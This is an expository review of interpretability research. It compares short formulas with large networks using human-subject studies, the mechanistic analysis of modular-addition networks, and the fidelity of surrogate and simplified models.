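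In the fourth experiment, participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction. All 800 used the two-input model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and half saw a warning in red when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no warning, people who could see the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who could not. People who got the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

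This is consistent with the coefficients distracting people, although the researchers did not measure attention directly. Guessing the model's prediction first cannot fully explain the effect, because it appeared without that step.

These experiments are strong evidence against assuming that people will catch a model's mistakes just because it is simple and they can see how it works. They do not establish that visible formulas make people worse at catching errors in general, because they tested only members of the public, in short sessions, with linear models of apartment prices. A property surveyor with an hour to study the coefficients might well notice the problem with bathrooms. A bank that wants its staff to override bad predictions should test whether they do, and a warning about unusual cases may help more than a shorter formula.

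### Longer rules that people find more convincing

Many interpretable models consist of rules, such as "if a mushroom smells foul, it is poisonous." Programs that learn rules usually favour short ones, partly because people assume short rules are easier to understand. Fürnkranz challenges this assumption in *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim ran five crowdsourcing experiments for *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), mostly asking people to compare a shorter rule with a longer one. People found longer rules more plausible in two of the four subject areas, and length made no difference in the other two.

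A long rule can describe a category more fully than a short one. In a standard collection of mushroom data, the rule that foul-smelling mushrooms are poisonous covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms. Another rule has five conditions, including a white veil, closely spaced gills and a silky stalk, and covers 2,192. Neither rule covers any edible mushrooms. The short rule is quicker to apply, but the long one gives a better idea of what the mushrooms look like.

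People may also find details convincing for bad reasons. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned about social justice as a student. About 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. They were wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Similarly, adding a condition to a rule can make it sound more plausible, even though the condition cannot increase the number of cases the rule covers.

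Familiarity also matters. Fürnkranz describes a study of rules that predict the quality of life in cities. People gave high ratings to a rule about having hosted the Summer Olympics and low ratings to one about the number of records made and companies based in a city, although both predicted well. The second rule was only slightly longer, but people had little idea why it should work.

These studies measured plausibility rather than comprehension, so they do not show that people can use longer rules more accurately. Fürnkranz also quotes a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, which concluded that larger models are sometimes more understandable. But in the same quotation they also describe understandability as negatively correlated with size, which would normally mean that larger models are less understandable, so the quotation is weak support for either view.

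Performance tests give size a clearer role. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the alien study, the researchers expected people to take longer to check a recommendation when the rules were longer or introduced new concepts. For example, one line defined "windy" as the alien checking the news or coughing, and later lines could then use the word. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that in Lage and colleagues' experiments, both the size of the model and the number of such concepts affected how well people could simulate it. (Huysmans and colleagues (2011) likewise measured accuracy as well as confidence when people worked with decision tables and trees.)

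A new concept can make the rules shorter, but it is one more thing for the reader to learn. Fürnkranz's example is a model that checks whether a list of yes-or-no answers contains an even number of yeses. With ten answers, a plain list needs 512 rules of ten conditions each. Intermediate concepts, such as "the first three answers contain an even number of yeses", reduce this to a few dozen rules at most. But to explain a single result, a reader needs only one of the 512 plain rules, whereas with the compact version they must understand every intermediate concept. The shorter model is better for learning how the whole system works, but the longer one may be better for checking a single case.

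### Reading short logical formulas

Engineers often use logical formulas to specify what a system such as a robot or a traffic light must do. Formulas in linear temporal logic describe how a system changes over time, using operators such as "always" and "eventually". They can be very short and have exact meanings, so they are a good test of whether such expressions are easy to understand.

Take two specifications for a light:

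- Always eventually green
- Eventually always green

Both formulas have three nodes and the same three symbols. The first requires that at every moment the light is green or will be green later. The second requires that from some moment on the light stays green. A light that alternates forever between red and green satisfies the first but not the second.

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) describes three ways to test whether people understand such formulas: translating a formula into English, translating an English sentence into a formula, and deciding whether a given sequence of states satisfies a formula. A person might pass one test and fail another. For example, someone can translate "always eventually green" into English word for word without knowing whether the alternating light satisfies it.

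*STL* (2023) concluded that temporal logic specifications are not inherently interpretable, although researchers in this field have often assumed that formal specifications are easy for people to understand. It found little evidence for that assumption in earlier work, most of which did not refer to any experiments with people. *STL* tested people with and without training in formal methods, asking them to judge whether specifications would make a system behave safely and reach its goal. The experts were overconfident about how well they understood the specifications, so even a specialist's assurance that a short specification is clear needs testing.

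## Comparing a short formula with a large network

None of these tests compared a formula with a network. The comparison depends on what a person wants to do with the model. They may want to predict its outputs, use it to explain something in the world, or trace how it calculates. A formula can be better than a network for one of these purposes and worse for another.

### Predicting an algorithm from its results

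Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, asked 1,250 people each to predict how one of 25 algorithms would rank social media posts. Participants were told nothing about the algorithm, but they saw political posts from Twitter/X in the order it had put them, with each post's date and number of likes, retweets, replies and views. After studying this feed for at least a minute, they answered ten practice questions with feedback and then 30 test questions without it. Each question asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would get 50% right.

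One algorithm was a short formula:

score = (likes − 20 × retweets) / views

The formula has seven nodes and scores 76.2 on Virgolin and colleagues' readability measure, better than a sum of eight variables. Another algorithm ranked posts by writing quality, as rated by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, whose calculation would not fit on a thousand pages. Yet people predicted the writing-quality ranking correctly at least 79.6% of the time, compared with at most about 60% for the formula.

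Popowski and colleagues explain such results with three conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | An algorithm that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The concept comes to mind easily | Ranking by the number of first-person pronouns |
| Compact | The behaviour fits a single concept | The formula with likes, retweets and views |
| Aligned | The algorithm applies the concept as a person would | Ranking by likes, with some posts swapped at random |

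Average accuracy was 85% for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the other 20.

Compactness here depends on which concepts people already have, rather than on length. The formula is short, but people have no concept that combines likes, retweets and views in that way. Writing quality is one familiar idea, even though computing it takes a huge network. Popowski and colleagues suggest that description length could measure compactness, but the language would need a symbol for writing quality, just as the heating engineer's language has a name for degrees of heating.

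Discovering the rule was the hard part for participants. Those who described the algorithm without error answered 97.5% of the test questions correctly. Anyone who has the formula can calculate that a post with 900 likes, 30 retweets and 10,000 views scores 0.03 and one with 200 likes, 2 retweets and 4,000 views scores 0.04, so the second ranks higher. No description of writing quality would let a person calculate whether GPT-4o will give a post 0.6 or 0.7. The formula is therefore more predictable than GPT-4o for someone who has it and needs exact scores. The test did not require such precision, because each question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth.

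Participants also sometimes predicted correctly without understanding the algorithm. Even for the five predictable algorithms, only 61% of participants described something close to the real rule, and few described writing quality exactly. In these posts, ranking by writing quality put the less toxic post first 85% of the time. Someone who noticed only toxicity could therefore do well, but would fail on a feed where many toxic posts were well written. One participant predicting the short formula's ranking always put the post with fewer words first and got 87% right.

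Popowski and colleagues claim that their three conditions are both necessary and sufficient for accurate prediction, but the experiment can't establish that much. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which conditions, and treated each condition as either met or not. In an earlier version of the study, people predicted a ranking by likes divided by views significantly better than chance, although the researchers had classed it as not compact. The researchers found that other visible features happened to agree with this ranking, and accuracy fell when they chose posts without those coincidences. They then left the algorithm out of the final study, partly because a rule with only two features was hard to classify. Still, the lowest accuracy for an algorithm that met all three conditions was 18 percentage points above the highest accuracy for one that did not, which is strong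 evidence that a short rule can be harder to predict than a huge network.

### Predicting with the calculation in view

Someone who can see a model's parameters does not need to guess the rule. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people three models to run by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability, and here the answer was yes if the probability was at least 0.5. The inputs had meaningless names like a and b, so participants could not use background knowledge.

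Participants saw the tree as a flowchart. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input value by its weight and adding up the results. For the network, they filled in the same kind of worksheet for every unit. After finding the output for one input, participants had to give the output for a slightly different one. They could look at their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it.

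The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a check on basic addition and confirmed that they had tried:

| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Guessing would get 50% right on each task and about 25% on both.

On the first input, the results for logistic regression and the network were too close to establish a difference. Both tasks were mostly arithmetic, though the network required more of it. On the changed input, people did better with logistic regression than with the network, where they did no better than chance could explain. A weight of −0.26 in a logistic regression means that raising the input always lowers the sum, whereas raising an input to a network can have opposite effects through different units and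 may switch some of them on or off.

These networks had three units in a hidden layer and a few dozen parameters at most, yet some people spent more than half an hour on one. Slack and colleagues proposed measuring how hard a model is to follow by counting the operations it performs on an input. In a decision tree, for example, reaching an end point five questions down took 17 operations, and reaching one ten questions down took 32. People's accuracy fell as the count rose for trees, but the researchers found no clear trend within regressions or networks. All the networks also needed more operations than any of the regressions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of operations from that of the type of model. People consistently failed with the largest networks, which took more than about 100 operations, while a large language model performs billions for every word it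 produces.

These percentages can't be compared directly with those for the social media feeds, because Slack and colleagues chose the changed inputs so that half of them reversed the answer, which makes for harder questions than a choice between the best and worst posts in a feed. But the two experiments test different ways of predicting a model. A careful reader who has a short formula can calculate its output. People can also predict a model of any size if they recognise a familiar concept in its behaviour. A bank's analysts may have its scoring formula, but its customers usually see only decisions, so a ten-term formula may be predictable to the analysts and no easier for customers to predict than a network.

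### One equation for a beam and for an exam

A person who can predict a model's outputs may still be unable to explain anything with it. Rowan and Doostan imagine an engineer who fixes one end of a beam, pushes on the other end with force F, and records how far it moves, u. A search for a short formula returns

u = aF − bF²

Suppose the formula for how far a force F moves the end of the beam is aF − bF², where a is 2 and b is 0.05. The formula gives a movement of 15 units for a force of 10 and 20 units for a force of 20, but only 15 units for a force of 30 and none for a force of 40. An engineer would see that it is absurd for a larger force to move the beam less, and would stop using the formula somewhere below 20. They would also recognise aF as the ordinary springiness of the beam and −bF² as a correction for the beam getting stiffer as it bends.

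Now let F be the hours a student spends studying and u their exam result compared with the average. The parameters and the curve are the same, but it is no longer obvious what either term stands for. The decline after 20 hours might be real, because exhausted students do badly, or it might be as meaningless as the prediction that the beam springs back. The formula is equally short in both cases, so its length cannot explain why it was easier to understand for the beam.

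The example also raises a problem for people who hope to discover laws by searching for short formulas. The engineer could interpret both terms only because mechanics already included them, and so learned little that was new. If a search returns something truly new, nobody knows enough to interpret it.

Chemists and physicists knew for decades that a simple equation relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, but the equation did not show that gases consist of moving molecules. Kepler's third law, published in 1619, states that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun (strictly, half the long axis of its elliptical orbit). A planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth therefore takes eight years to complete an orbit. Kepler could predict this, but he did not know why the law was true.

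Newton supplied the reason about 70 years later. For a circular orbit of radius r and period T, a planet has to accelerate towards the Sun at a rate of 4π²r/T². Gravity provides an acceleration of GM/r², where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant. Setting these equal gives

T² = (4π²/GM) r³

This is Kepler's law, but the constant of proportionality now depends explicitly on the star's mass. An orbit around a star with a quarter of the Sun's mass would take twice as long as one of the same size around the Sun, which nobody could work out from Kepler's formula alone.

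### When the longer expression is easier to interpret

Rowan and Doostan go further and argue that a longer expression can be the more interpretable one. Their long example comes from researchers who trained a sparse network to describe a rubber-like material:

Ψ = 0.398J + 3.095 log((1 + e^(−1.356I₂))^1.314 (e^(0.755I₁) + 1)^0.515 (e^(0.135I₁ − 0.319I₂ − 0.329J) + 1)^1.874 + 1) − 6.686

Here J measures the change in the material's volume, and I₁ and I₂ measure how it has stretched. The shorter example is an imagined discovery about c, the concentration of a substance in a stream, at position x and time t:

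∂c/∂t = −λ₁ ∂c/∂x + λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² + λ₃c − λ₄|∂c/∂x|c

The first three terms on the right describe familiar processes: the current carrying the substance along, the substance spreading out, and a chemical reaction. No known process corresponds to the last term. Rowan and Doostan conclude that the longer expression, Ψ, is interpretable and the last term of the shorter one is not. Ψ is the energy stored in the deformed material, and its place in the theory of materials is clear even though nobody can see how it behaves by looking at the expression. Rowan and Doostan would still call Ψ interpretable if it were an ordinary network written out in full.

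This follows from their definition of interpretability as a connection to basic physical principles, since Ψ then counts as an empirical part of a model derived from those principles. But the definition is hard to apply consistently. The concentration equation rests on the conservation of mass, and a researcher could call its mysterious term an empirical part too, a reaction whose rate depends on how sharply the concentration changes. Rowan and Doostan accept that the line between an empirical part and an uninterpretable one differs between fields. Their example also compares the role of a whole expression with that of a single term. Knowing that Ψ is an energy doesn't help an engineer judge whether the network gives the right energy for a material stretched to twice its length.

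On this view, short formulas still have one advantage, which is that someone may later derive them from basic principles, as Newton did with Kepler's law. Nobody expects to derive a particular network with thousands of weights in this way.

### A definition based on form

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate how a model turns inputs into outputs. This depends mainly on the model's form, so Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the constant G had the wrong value. The paper defines explainability as the ability to connect the model with what scientists already know about the subject.

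The two definitions classify the same examples differently:

| Model | Interpretable for Rowan and Doostan | Interpretable for Gambhir and colleagues | Explainable for Gambhir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam equation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same equation for study hours | No | Yes | No |
| Kepler's laws in 1619 | No | Yes | No |
| Energy expression Ψ, as a large network | Yes | Only slightly | Largely |

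(Apart from Rowan and Doostan's verdicts on Kepler's laws and Ψ, these entries apply the definitions to cases that the researchers did not classify themselves.)

Much of the disagreement is about the word "interpretable". Both groups would agree that anyone can follow the study-hours equation and that nobody knows what its terms mean. But the definition matters when, for example, a company advertises an "interpretable" ten-term formula. The company has promised a readable form under one definition and a known mechanism under the other, and most customers will assume they are getting both.

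Gambhir and colleagues start from the principle that machine-learned models differ from traditional scientific ones only in size. They compare interpretability to Kolmogorov complexity, but their definition of interpretability avoids that measure's weaknesses because it refers to what a person can understand.

They also think that explaining a model requires interpreting at least part of it first, since a scientist has to identify some component or pattern before connecting it with anything known. But a little interpretation can be enough. For example, if a network imitates a slow physics simulation, they think the network can remain a black box as long as researchers know the physics behind the simulation and have checked where the imitation fails.

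### Evidence that a model matches the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is a lack of evidence connecting the model with what it is supposed to represent, rather than the model's complexity. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty".

Two of her examples are large, opaque networks that classify photographs. One detects skin cancer, and it can support some understanding of the disease because doctors have long known that the appearance of a mole or blemish is related to whether it is cancerous. The other predicts people's sexual orientation from pictures of their faces. It supports very little understanding of its subject because no comparable body of evidence connects sexual orientation with the shape of a face, and the network may be relying on differences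 in grooming or in how people photograph themselves.

The study-hours equation fits this argument well. It is very simple, but it lacks evidence that studying affects results in the way its two terms suggest.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that Sullivan's claim depends on what counts as understanding. We can learn from an opaque network that photographs contain the information needed to detect skin cancer, but Räz and Beisbart consider this a weak kind of understanding. To explain why a particular blemish is likely to be cancerous, a doctor would need to understand the network well enough to know what in the picture made the difference.

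Florian Boge's *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022) raises a related problem. Researchers may not know how training produced a network, and they may not know what the network has learned from the data. If they don't know what it has learned, they can't turn its successful predictions into an explanation.

A skin cancer network provides evidence for these replies. Researchers found that it was more likely to classify a picture as cancerous if the picture contained a ruler, which dermatologists often put next to a blemish that worries them. The medical evidence about how skin cancer looks was still sound, but it did not apply to a network that was partly detecting rulers.

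To explain something with a model, people need to know what the model relies on and have evidence that the world works the same way. They can see what a short formula relies on by reading its variables, but its shortness is not evidence that the world works that way. With a large network, people have to work to find out what the model relies on and to gather that evidence.

### Finding out how a network adds

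Tracing the calculation is a different task again, and a short formula can be perfectly accurate about a network's outputs without describing how the network produces them. The best-studied example is modular addition, which gives the remainder when a sum is divided by a fixed number:

(a + b) mod 113

The expression (a + b) mod 113 adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. If a is 100 and b is 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. The expression has five nodes: a, b, 113, the addition and the mod operation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network they had trained to do the same task. The network is built like a language model and has over 200,000 parameters. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each possible answer, and the highest-scoring answer is its output.

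The five-node expression gives the right output for every pair of numbers, but so would a table of the answers for all 12,769 pairs, or a program that adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Early in training, the network itself had more or less memorised the pairs it was trained on, about 30% of the total, and did badly on the rest. It became accurate on all of them only much later.

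Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle, as a 12-hour clock does. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started. Measured clockwise from 12, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. These angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

The network stores each number's position as a cosine and a sine rather than an angle. To add two angles in this form, it needs the identities that students learn in trigonometry:

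cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, 30 degrees on the clock. For 9 and 5, the first line gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

The network then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other candidate. On the clock, the right answer, 2, scores 1, and 3 scores 0.866.

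With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are so close together that the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using five circles at once. On each circle, consecutive numbers are k places apart out of 113, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the next number about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Its predictions got worse when they removed any one of the five circles from its output, and improved when they removed the traces of all the other possible circles. These results are much better evidence for the account than the trigonometric formula's correct answers, since the lookup table gives the same answers.

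The trigonometric account is longer than the five-node expression and requires more mathematics, so it is worse for someone who only wants to know what the network will output. It is useful to someone who wants to know why a damaged or altered network makes its mistakes.

### How later researchers revised the account

Other networks trained on the same task use a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described networks that average the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles.

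On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7. The midpoint between 3 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum from the line, like choosing between slices of a pizza.

This method has a weakness that the first does not. The numbers 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. The score for a candidate c is

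|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

and the first factor shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides. With 113 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but on a circle where k is 1, two numbers 56 apart produce a signal of only about 1% of full strength. On a circle where k is 2, the same pair has almost full strength, so using several circles solves the problem.

The five-node expression is identical for both methods, so nobody could use it to predict which pairs give a network a weak signal. Zhong and colleagues told the methods apart by checking whether the score for the right answer depended on the distance between a and b. They found that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could switch it from one method to the other, and that some networks ran several imperfect versions of these methods in parallel. Understanding one trained network therefore doesn't guarantee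 understanding another that was trained on the same task and data and performs equally well.

Both accounts also left a gap. The hidden units in these networks apply max(0, z), and it was unclear how they carried out the trigonometry. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues addressed this for the second method in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). The network has to double the angle of the midpoint, so that 7 o'clock becomes 14, or 2. Doubling also sends 1 o'clock to 2, which is why opposite directions give the same answer. The hidden units do this by approximating an integral:

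∫ max(0, cos(θ − φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ)

where θ is the angle of the midpoint and φ runs once around the circle. Each hidden unit has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. With enough units, the rectangles add up to nearly the exact value.

Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the different methods are versions of a single, more abstract one. On their account, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. If they are right, the two kinds of network share a method at one level of detail and differ at another. Anyone who claims to know how a network works therefore has to specify the level. Even for addition, researchers needed several rounds of work to describe the levels below the equation.

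## Fitting a simple model to a network and measuring the match

Tracing a network's calculation takes so much work that people who need an explanation of a large network often fit a simpler model to it, called a surrogate, and read that instead.

### How to fit a surrogate

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Run the network on them and record its outputs.
3. Fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, a linear model or a formula, to those outputs.
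4. Measure how closely the simple model matches the network on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

The simple model learns from the network's outputs, not from true outcomes. A bank that wants a short decision tree to imitate its loan network would fit the tree to the network's decisions rather than to records of who repaid. The inputs can come from the network's training data but don't have to, as Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding surrogate explanations*.

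Being able to make up inputs helps when fitting a decision tree, because the tree divides its examples at every question and few are left near the ends of its branches. In the mid-1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published a method that solves this problem for trees extracted from networks. When a branch runs short of examples, the method generates more inputs that belong there and uses the network to label them.

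Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs. For yes-or-no outputs, the usual measure is the share of inputs on which the two agree. This measure can mislead when one answer is rare. If a network refuses 95 of every 100 applicants, a surrogate that refuses everyone agrees with it 95% of the time. Poyiadzi and colleagues report agreement separately for each answer, which would show that this surrogate matches none of the approvals.

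For numerical outputs, the usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

where f is the network, g is the surrogate, and f̄ is the network's average output on the inputs tested. A perfect match gives 1. A surrogate that always outputs the average scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

A larger surrogate can match the network better but is harder to read. In an example from Poyiadzi and colleagues, a tree with seven end points agreed with a toy classifier on 92% of a grid of points. Closer agreement would require a bigger tree or one that covers a smaller range of inputs.

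### Fitting near a single input

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, covers less ground. It explains the output for a single input x with a surrogate that only has to match the network nearby. Of all the surrogates of a chosen type, it looks for the one that minimises

Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over altered copies of x, each written z. The weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from x, so mismatches near x count most. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of terms. For example, to explain how a network classified an email, LIME deletes words at random, records how the output changes, and fits a weighted sum that uses a few of the words.

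Suppose a surrogate with three terms has a weighted mismatch of 0.30, one with six terms has a mismatch of 0.22, and each term adds a penalty of 0.05. The totals are 0.45 and 0.52, so we choose the shorter surrogate. In practice, LIME usually sets a maximum number of terms instead of adding a penalty for each one.

The building's network shows why the size of the neighbourhood matters. If the thermostat is at 20 and the outdoor temperature x₂ is near 10, the line 44 − 2x₂ matches the network exactly, and each extra degree outside lowers energy use by two units. Near 30 degrees, the line 3x₂ − 56 matches exactly, and each extra degree raises energy use by three units. For temperatures spread evenly from 0 to 40, the best line is 19 + 0.5x₂. It has an R² of only 0.14 and suggests that warmer weather always raises energy use a little.

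Poyiadzi and colleagues observed a similar reversal in a network trained to separate two groups of points shaped like half-moons. They fitted surrogates around the same point with neighbourhoods of different sizes. One input had a positive weight in the widest neighbourhood and a negative weight in narrower ones. To see how much chance mattered, they also fitted 500 surrogates for every neighbourhood size, each to a different random sample of 200 points. Accuracy tended to fall as the neighbourhood grew, and one of the weights again changed sign.

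One recommendation is to fit surrogates to neighbourhoods of a range of sizes, because no single size is right for every purpose. A short, accurate surrogate is easy to find for a very small neighbourhood, but it applies to almost nothing except the case it explains.

### Fidelity on different inputs

Suppose a network computes x² exactly, and someone fits a straight line to its outputs. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is x − 1/6, with an R² of 0.94. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best line is flat at 1/3, with an R² of 0. The network and the type of surrogate are the same in both cases, so fidelity depends on the set of inputs as well as on the two models.

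The line x − 1/6, fitted on the narrow range, does even worse on the wide one. At x = −1, it gives about −1.17 when the network gives 1, and its R² on the wide range is −6.6. Testing the line on fresh inputs would not reveal the problem if those inputs also lay between 0 and 1.

### Turning parts of a network into formulas

When the surrogate is a formula found by symbolic regression, the procedure is called symbolic distillation. Searching for a formula becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows, so distilling one part of a network is often easier than distilling the whole.

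Miles Cranmer and colleagues did this in 2020 with networks that predict how particles move. For each pair of particles, the network computes a "message" from a few quantities such as their positions and masses. It adds up the messages each particle receives and uses the total to predict the particle's acceleration. By fitting formulas to the messages, the researchers recovered the force laws behind the simulated data. They also distilled a formula from a network trained on simulations of dark matter, and the formula predicted unfamiliar data better than the network did.

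*SymTorch* (2026), which presents a software package for distilling parts of networks, reports recovering force laws in the same way. It also reports finding the exact solutions of several physical equations, including the heat equation, from networks trained on sparse data. These cases are favourable because a short formula was known to exist.

The results for language models are less promising. *SymTorch* also fits formulas to some of a language model's layers. The formulas did better than skipping those layers, and better than a standard compression method on its own. But skipping a layer is a crude alternative, so doing better than that doesn't show that the formulas match the layers closely or that anyone can read them.

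A surrogate can also use different inputs than the network does. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) fits a formula to the output of a network that classifies sprays of particles by whether a quark or a gluon produced them. The formula uses summary quantities that physicists already know, which makes it easier to interpret but limits its fidelity. If the network gives different scores to two sprays with identical summaries, no formula built from those summaries can match both scores.

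Most symbolic regression programs search at random, so different runs may return different formulas. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes fitting formulas to a network's predictions in 50 independent runs and counting how often each component appeared. This guards against picking one attractive formula after seeing the results.

### Matching the network but not the truth

Fidelity compares a surrogate with the network, so it doesn't measure how accurately either predicts the true outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025) examined the difference between fidelity and accuracy in *Faithful to What?*. For each data set, he fitted a linear model to the true outcomes, trained a network on the same outcomes, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. His "linearity score" is the fidelity measure above, R², calculated between the network's outputs and those of the best linear surrogate.

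The first data set was artificial, with y = x sin(x) plus some noise and x between −4 and 4. The second contained people's medical insurance costs:

| Data | Linearity score | Linear model: R² on true outcomes | Network: R² on true outcomes | Surrogate: R² on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x sin(x) | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The artificial curve is symmetrical around zero, like x², so no straight line fits it well, and every measure shows this. On the insurance data, the surrogate matched the network closely but predicted costs worse than the linear model fitted directly to the costs.

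A surrogate can have high fidelity to a network and still miss everything the network added over a linear model. The network explained 87% of the variation in costs and the linear model explained 78%, about nine-tenths as much. A surrogate could miss the remaining tenth completely and still have a fidelity of about 0.9.

The surrogate loses partly because of how the comparison is set up, though. On the data used for fitting, the linear model has the smallest squared error of any straight line, so a linear surrogate can at best tie with it. The gap is still surprisingly large. At 0.11, it exceeds the network's advantage over the linear model. Eshbaugh's abstract mentions several cases in which a high-fidelity surrogate lost to a linear model, but his tables show only one, the insurance data.

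His third experiment used California house prices. He trained the network on areas in the middle 80% by income, then tested it there and on the top and bottom 10%. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and top groups, but only 0.289 in the bottom group. The surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle group and 0.086 lower in the top group. A bank that monitored only fidelity would therefore not notice that the network had become the worse predictor in high-income areas.

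### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified network that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on inputs unlike the training data. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict closing brackets. After `([]{`, for example, the next closing bracket must be `}`, because `{` is the most recent bracket still open. The nesting depth there is two, because two brackets are open.

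The training strings used 20 types of bracket and had a maximum depth of ten. The researchers then tested the networks on three kinds of string:

- Familiar patterns of opening and closing, with different types of bracket
- New patterns
- Strings nested more than ten deep

The networks made no mistakes on the familiar patterns and almost none on the new ones, and they were right about 75% of the time on the deeper strings.

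The networks had two attention layers, which move information between positions in a string. The first appeared to compute the depth at each position, and the second used the depth to find the bracket that needed closing. In the second layer, each position has a "query" and a "key", both lists of 32 numbers, and the layer reads mostly from positions whose keys match the current query.

Friedman and colleagues simplified this second layer in three ways. One version used singular value decomposition to keep only the few directions in which the lists of numbers varied most. Another sorted the lists into clusters and replaced each list with the centre of its cluster. The last left the lists unchanged but made the layer read only from the best-matching position, instead of blending several.

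Reducing the 32 numbers to four left almost every prediction unchanged on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from those of the original, which still got nearly everything right. A version with eight directions also failed on some strings of depth 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. Anyone who relied on these simplifications would have underestimated how well the original handles unfamiliar strings. Clustering led to similar gaps between the simplified version and the original.

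The researchers found a likely reason for these failures. Matching brackets always have an even number of other brackets between them, so the networks encode whether the depth is odd or even. This information is prominent in the queries and keys. The simplified networks preserved it but lost some detail about the exact depth. What they preserved was usually enough on familiar patterns.

Simplifying the network to read only from the best match had the opposite effect. The simplified network agreed with the original on both familiar and new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate on deeper strings, so it would have led people to overestimate the original. Because this simplification doesn't depend on any sample of inputs, fitting to a wider range of inputs can't be a complete solution.

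The gaps were less consistent on more realistic data. Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java code, then simplified the queries and keys in one "head", or part of the attention mechanism, at a time. Agreement was lower on code in JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but more deeply nested Java code caused no noticeable drop. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language. That head helps the network copy earlier text, which requires finding exactly the right place. The gaps were smaller for spaces and common keywords, which the network can often predict from nearby characters.

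In a third task, translating instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, there was a small gap for longer sequences and none for instructions that used a familiar word in new combinations. All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so the experiments do not show how large the gaps would be in a commercial language model.

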